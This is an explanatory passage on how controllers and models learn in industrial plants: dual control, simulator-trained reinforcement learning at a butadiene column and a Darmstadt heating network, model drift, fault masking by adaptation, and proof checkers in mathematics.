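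But if the tank is already at 80 °C, this cautious controller leaves the valve alone and so gets no data on the coolant's effect. A dual controller may still move the valve slightly, because that data will be useful when strong feed arrives.

*Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) describes two ways to design a controller that experiments as it runs. An explicit design adds a reward for informative moves, and an engineer has to choose the reward's weight. An implicit design calculates how much each experimental move would improve later control, which requires no such weight but takes more computing.

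*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) describes a way to limit the risk of experimenting. The controller first plans a course with a permitted region around it, then picks the most informative inputs whose predicted results stay inside that region. The protection depends on the assumptions used to define the region. If the reaction speeds up with temperature and the controller's model leaves this out, an input that the model predicts is safe may be harmful.

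Some questions can't be answered safely by experimenting on the plant. Changing the temperature by a degree or two around 80 °C reveals almost nothing about the temperature at which the reaction runs away, and a change large enough to reveal it could destroy the tank, so it has to be found by testing a few grams in a laboratory. Similarly, a maintenance crew can run a few pumps to failure on a test stand, where a failure destroys only the pump.

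### Trained in a simulator, then put to work

Reinforcement learning normally relies on many trials, including bad ones, which are unacceptable in a chemical plant. The automation company Yokogawa and the Japanese chemical company JSR avoided bad trials in the best-known industrial case. In 2022 they let a learned controller run part of a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

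According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller learned its policy in a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then compared its choices with past operating data, including how it would have handled earlier problems, and with live data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* adds that operators reviewed the controller's recommendations for six months and typed in the ones they accepted. It got direct control only after this review, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still active.

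The model controlled the plant for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control over about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. The same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. When Control Global reported on it, it had been working for more than four years.

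This is an impressive record of reliability, though the companies themselves reported it, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The 40% figure compares the controller with earlier manual operation, so any good automatic controller might have achieved part of the saving. The case is also weak evidence for learning by experiment on a plant, because the published accounts describe learning in a simulator and checking on site, and none describes the controller continuing to learn from its own results.

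The same approach failed in Darmstadt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a controller for the heating network of a research factory, which has a boiler, heat storage and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. The engineers had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the factory, and over two days its totals for electricity and gas were within about 6% of the real ones.

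| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The simulated comparison covers 90 days, but the real one covers only three days for each controller, with different starting conditions, so the small difference in real cost means little. The shortfall in temperature is harder to dismiss. Several of the simulator's parameters had ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges during calibration, which was a warning because it often means that the parameters are compensating for something the model leaves out.

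Two differences may explain why the Japanese controller transferred and the Darmstadt one did not. The Japanese team spent six months checking recommendations against the real column, and it chose a task that conventional automation had not solved. In Darmstadt, the alternative was a set of rules that already worked well. This explanation is plausible, but two cases are too few to confirm it.

### Learning on the real machine

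Some machines are safe enough for a program to learn on directly. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares two versions of a program that adjusts a force controller while it runs, one trained on the real actuator and the other in a simulation. They did about equally well on one test signal, but the version trained on the real actuator had 12 to 14% lower errors on the other three.

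The controller in the cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane also learned on site. For most decisions, it chose the action with the lowest total of predicted energy use and a penalty for disagreement among its networks. When it explored, it subtracted the penalty instead, so disagreement made an action more likely to be chosen. Before choosing, it discarded any action that the networks predicted would break a limit.

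Luo and colleagues could collect only about 300 samples a day, and the building managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. The new controller's savings grew during the trials, possibly because it had more data, but the engineers were also fixing software and autumn weather left more room for savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

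A learner that already has a large record may still need trials of its own. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared two learners that used the same method on 31 simulated tasks. The first practised each task and stored everything that happened. The second started with that full record but could not try anything itself. It generally did worse because it could not correct its own mistakes.

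Letting the second learner collect some data of its own largely restored its performance. It needed about 6% as much data as was already stored, if the program requested new trials only when the model's errors rose. Training on just the later, more skilful half of the stored data made performance worse, because skilled behaviour covers fewer situations. This suggests that the records of a well-run plant are a poor source for learning control.

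The 6% leaves out the test runs that the program used to decide when it needed more data, and on a plant those would be trials too. Even 6% could mean a long experiment, because it is 6% of a million steps. At the cooling plants' 300 samples a day, those 60,000 steps would take about 200 days, though plants may well need fewer because their tasks are different.

### Keeping a model current

Engineers usually handle change by retraining the model on a schedule, using a moving window of recent data. Suppose deposits suddenly lower the reactor's k to 0.04, so that at its usual load and flow the tank settles at 95 °C instead of 80. If the model averages the last 30 days of such readings, it predicts 85 °C ten days after the change and needs another 20 days to reach 95. With a three-day window it would reach 95 in three days, but its estimates would be noisier. By July, it would also have lost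 what it learned about winter, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Just-in-time learning keeps the whole record and builds a new model for every prediction. For a load of 170 kilowatts and a flow of 57 litres a minute, the program looks up the most similar past readings, fits a small model to them, makes the prediction and discards the model. This handles seasons well, but Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) note in *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model* that it needs more computing and memory, and that it may fail in a new operating mode with no history to look up. If k has changed, the readings closest in load and flow may come from the years when the tank was clean, so the search also has to take the age of the readings into account.

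Transfer learning starts from the old network and adjusts it with a small amount of new data. Ashraf and colleagues tried this at a 660-megawatt coal-fired power station in Pakistan. Their network predicted the drop in gas pressure across an air preheater, which uses hot exhaust gas to warm incoming air. They trained it on data from January and counted it as having failed once its daily error was more than twice the original test error three times in a row. This happened between 7 and 10 April.

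Ashraf and colleagues then compared ways of updating the network, using either five-day or eight-day batches of data. With five-day batches, adjusting only the last layer gave the lowest error (0.040, against 0.056 for an ensemble and 0.067 for adjusting every layer). They name the ensemble as the best choice here, but their own error figures don't support that. With eight-day batches, adjusting every layer was best, with an error of 0.038, as good as the original network's in January. Resetting every layer probably takes more information than a five-day batch provides. The January readings were also ten-minute averages and the April ones eight-minute averages, so the plant itself may account for only part of the failure.

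Another option is to keep the old model and add a new one. Boca de Giuli and colleagues tested this on a simulated district heating system. They trained a network on a week in which they deliberately varied the temperature of the supplied water, while customers' demand stayed between 100 and 300 kilowatts. On a similar day its fit was 71.2%, where 100% is perfect. When the demand range rose to 150 to 350 kilowatts, the fit fell to 26.3%. They then trained a second network on a week of the new conditions. The table shows the results of a test with one day under the old conditions and one under the new.

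| Model | Fit |
|---|---|
| First network | 48.6% |
| Second network | 42.0% |
| One network trained on both weeks | 42.1% |
| Plain average of the two networks | 54.1% |
| Average weighted by similarity to each network's data | 69.5% |
| Weighted average with continuous correction | 92.9% |

The continuous correction is a Gaussian process that learns from the model's errors over, at most, the past four hours. It accounts for much of the final result, but it needs fresh measurements every five minutes, so it should help less with a forecast for tomorrow or with a quantity that the laboratory reports only at the end of a shift. The single network's poor score shows that adding new data to the old and retraining does not always help.

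### Adapting to a fault

Updating can also hide the problem that a model was meant to detect. For example, the pressure drop across a preheater rises as ash clogs it, so a model that keeps adjusting to recent pressure drops may come to treat a clogged preheater as normal.

Some methods adapt to every batch of incoming data. Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN), for example, rescales the signals inside a network using the average and standard deviation of the current batch. Applied directly to the reactor's thermometer, this rescaling could hide a fault. The training temperatures average 80 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, so by that standard a reading of 90 °C is ten standard deviations too high. If a fault holds the whole batch near 90 °C, the rescaled readings average zero and no longer show the fault.

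Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, measured the effect at an industrial-scale test facility that pumps mixtures of air and water. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of faulty readings that raised an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1. On a gradual air leak, a detector that never adapted scored 0.62, while one using AdaBN scored 0.36. But when a fault diverted the flow, AdaBN raised the score from 0.11 to 0.51, so never adapting is not a safe rule either.

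The paper's own method adapts only to changes in the variables that operators set, such as the incoming flows of air and water, because a change of settings is usually deliberate, while an unexplained change in the other measurements may be a fault. It scored 0.76 on the leak and 0.69 on the diverted flow.

Feedback can break that assumption, because deposits in our reactor first show up in the coolant flow, which the plant's controls set. Suppose the flow needed at 150 kilowatts rises from 50 to 59 litres a minute over nine months. If engineers refit the model every month and set the alarm at 3 litres a minute above its prediction, the alarm never sounds, because the flow rises by only 1 litre a minute each month. A simple precaution is to keep an unchanged copy of the model fitted when the tank was clean. By the ninth month, the actual flow is 9 litres a minute above that copy's prediction.

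### When the experiment is a proof

Mathematics shows how far learning can go when trials take few resources and their results are certain. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* accompanied the proof.

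Here the formal check came after the discovery, but a checker can also supply the training signal, as Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). Their system, AlphaProof, searched for proofs of millions of formal statements, and Lean determined which attempts succeeded. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original. Such a system starts from past mathematics, but much of what it learns comes from attempts that nobody had made before.

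A proof checker that takes one second per attempt can check 86,400 attempts a day, while the cooling plants gave about 300 noisy readings a day. A bad trial at a plant could leave a building too warm, but a failed proof harms nobody, and the checker's result will be the same next year. The more basic difference is that a theorem follows from axioms already on record, so enough reasoning can reach it, but a proof checker can't help determine whether k is 0.05 or 0.04 today because no existing record implies the answer.

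Physics is an intermediate case. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Astronomers in 1911 already knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain, which was a strong clue. But the record also contained a wrong result from Einstein, who calculated that year that the Sun bends starlight only about half as much as his finished theory predicts.

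Models with early cut-off dates already exist. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained from scratch on text up to 1913, before the First World War. It is a tool for studying how people wrote and thought at the time, but a poor candidate for Hassabis's test. It has 4 billion parameters and trained on about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while large modern models train on trillions. It could therefore fail to derive relativity simply because it had too little text. Researchers would also need to check any success carefully, because a few later documents with the wrong date could reveal the answer.

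Even a model that passed the test would have had only a theory in 1911, with no measurement to decide between the two predicted values for how much the Sun bends starlight. Astronomers made that measurement in 1919 by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse.
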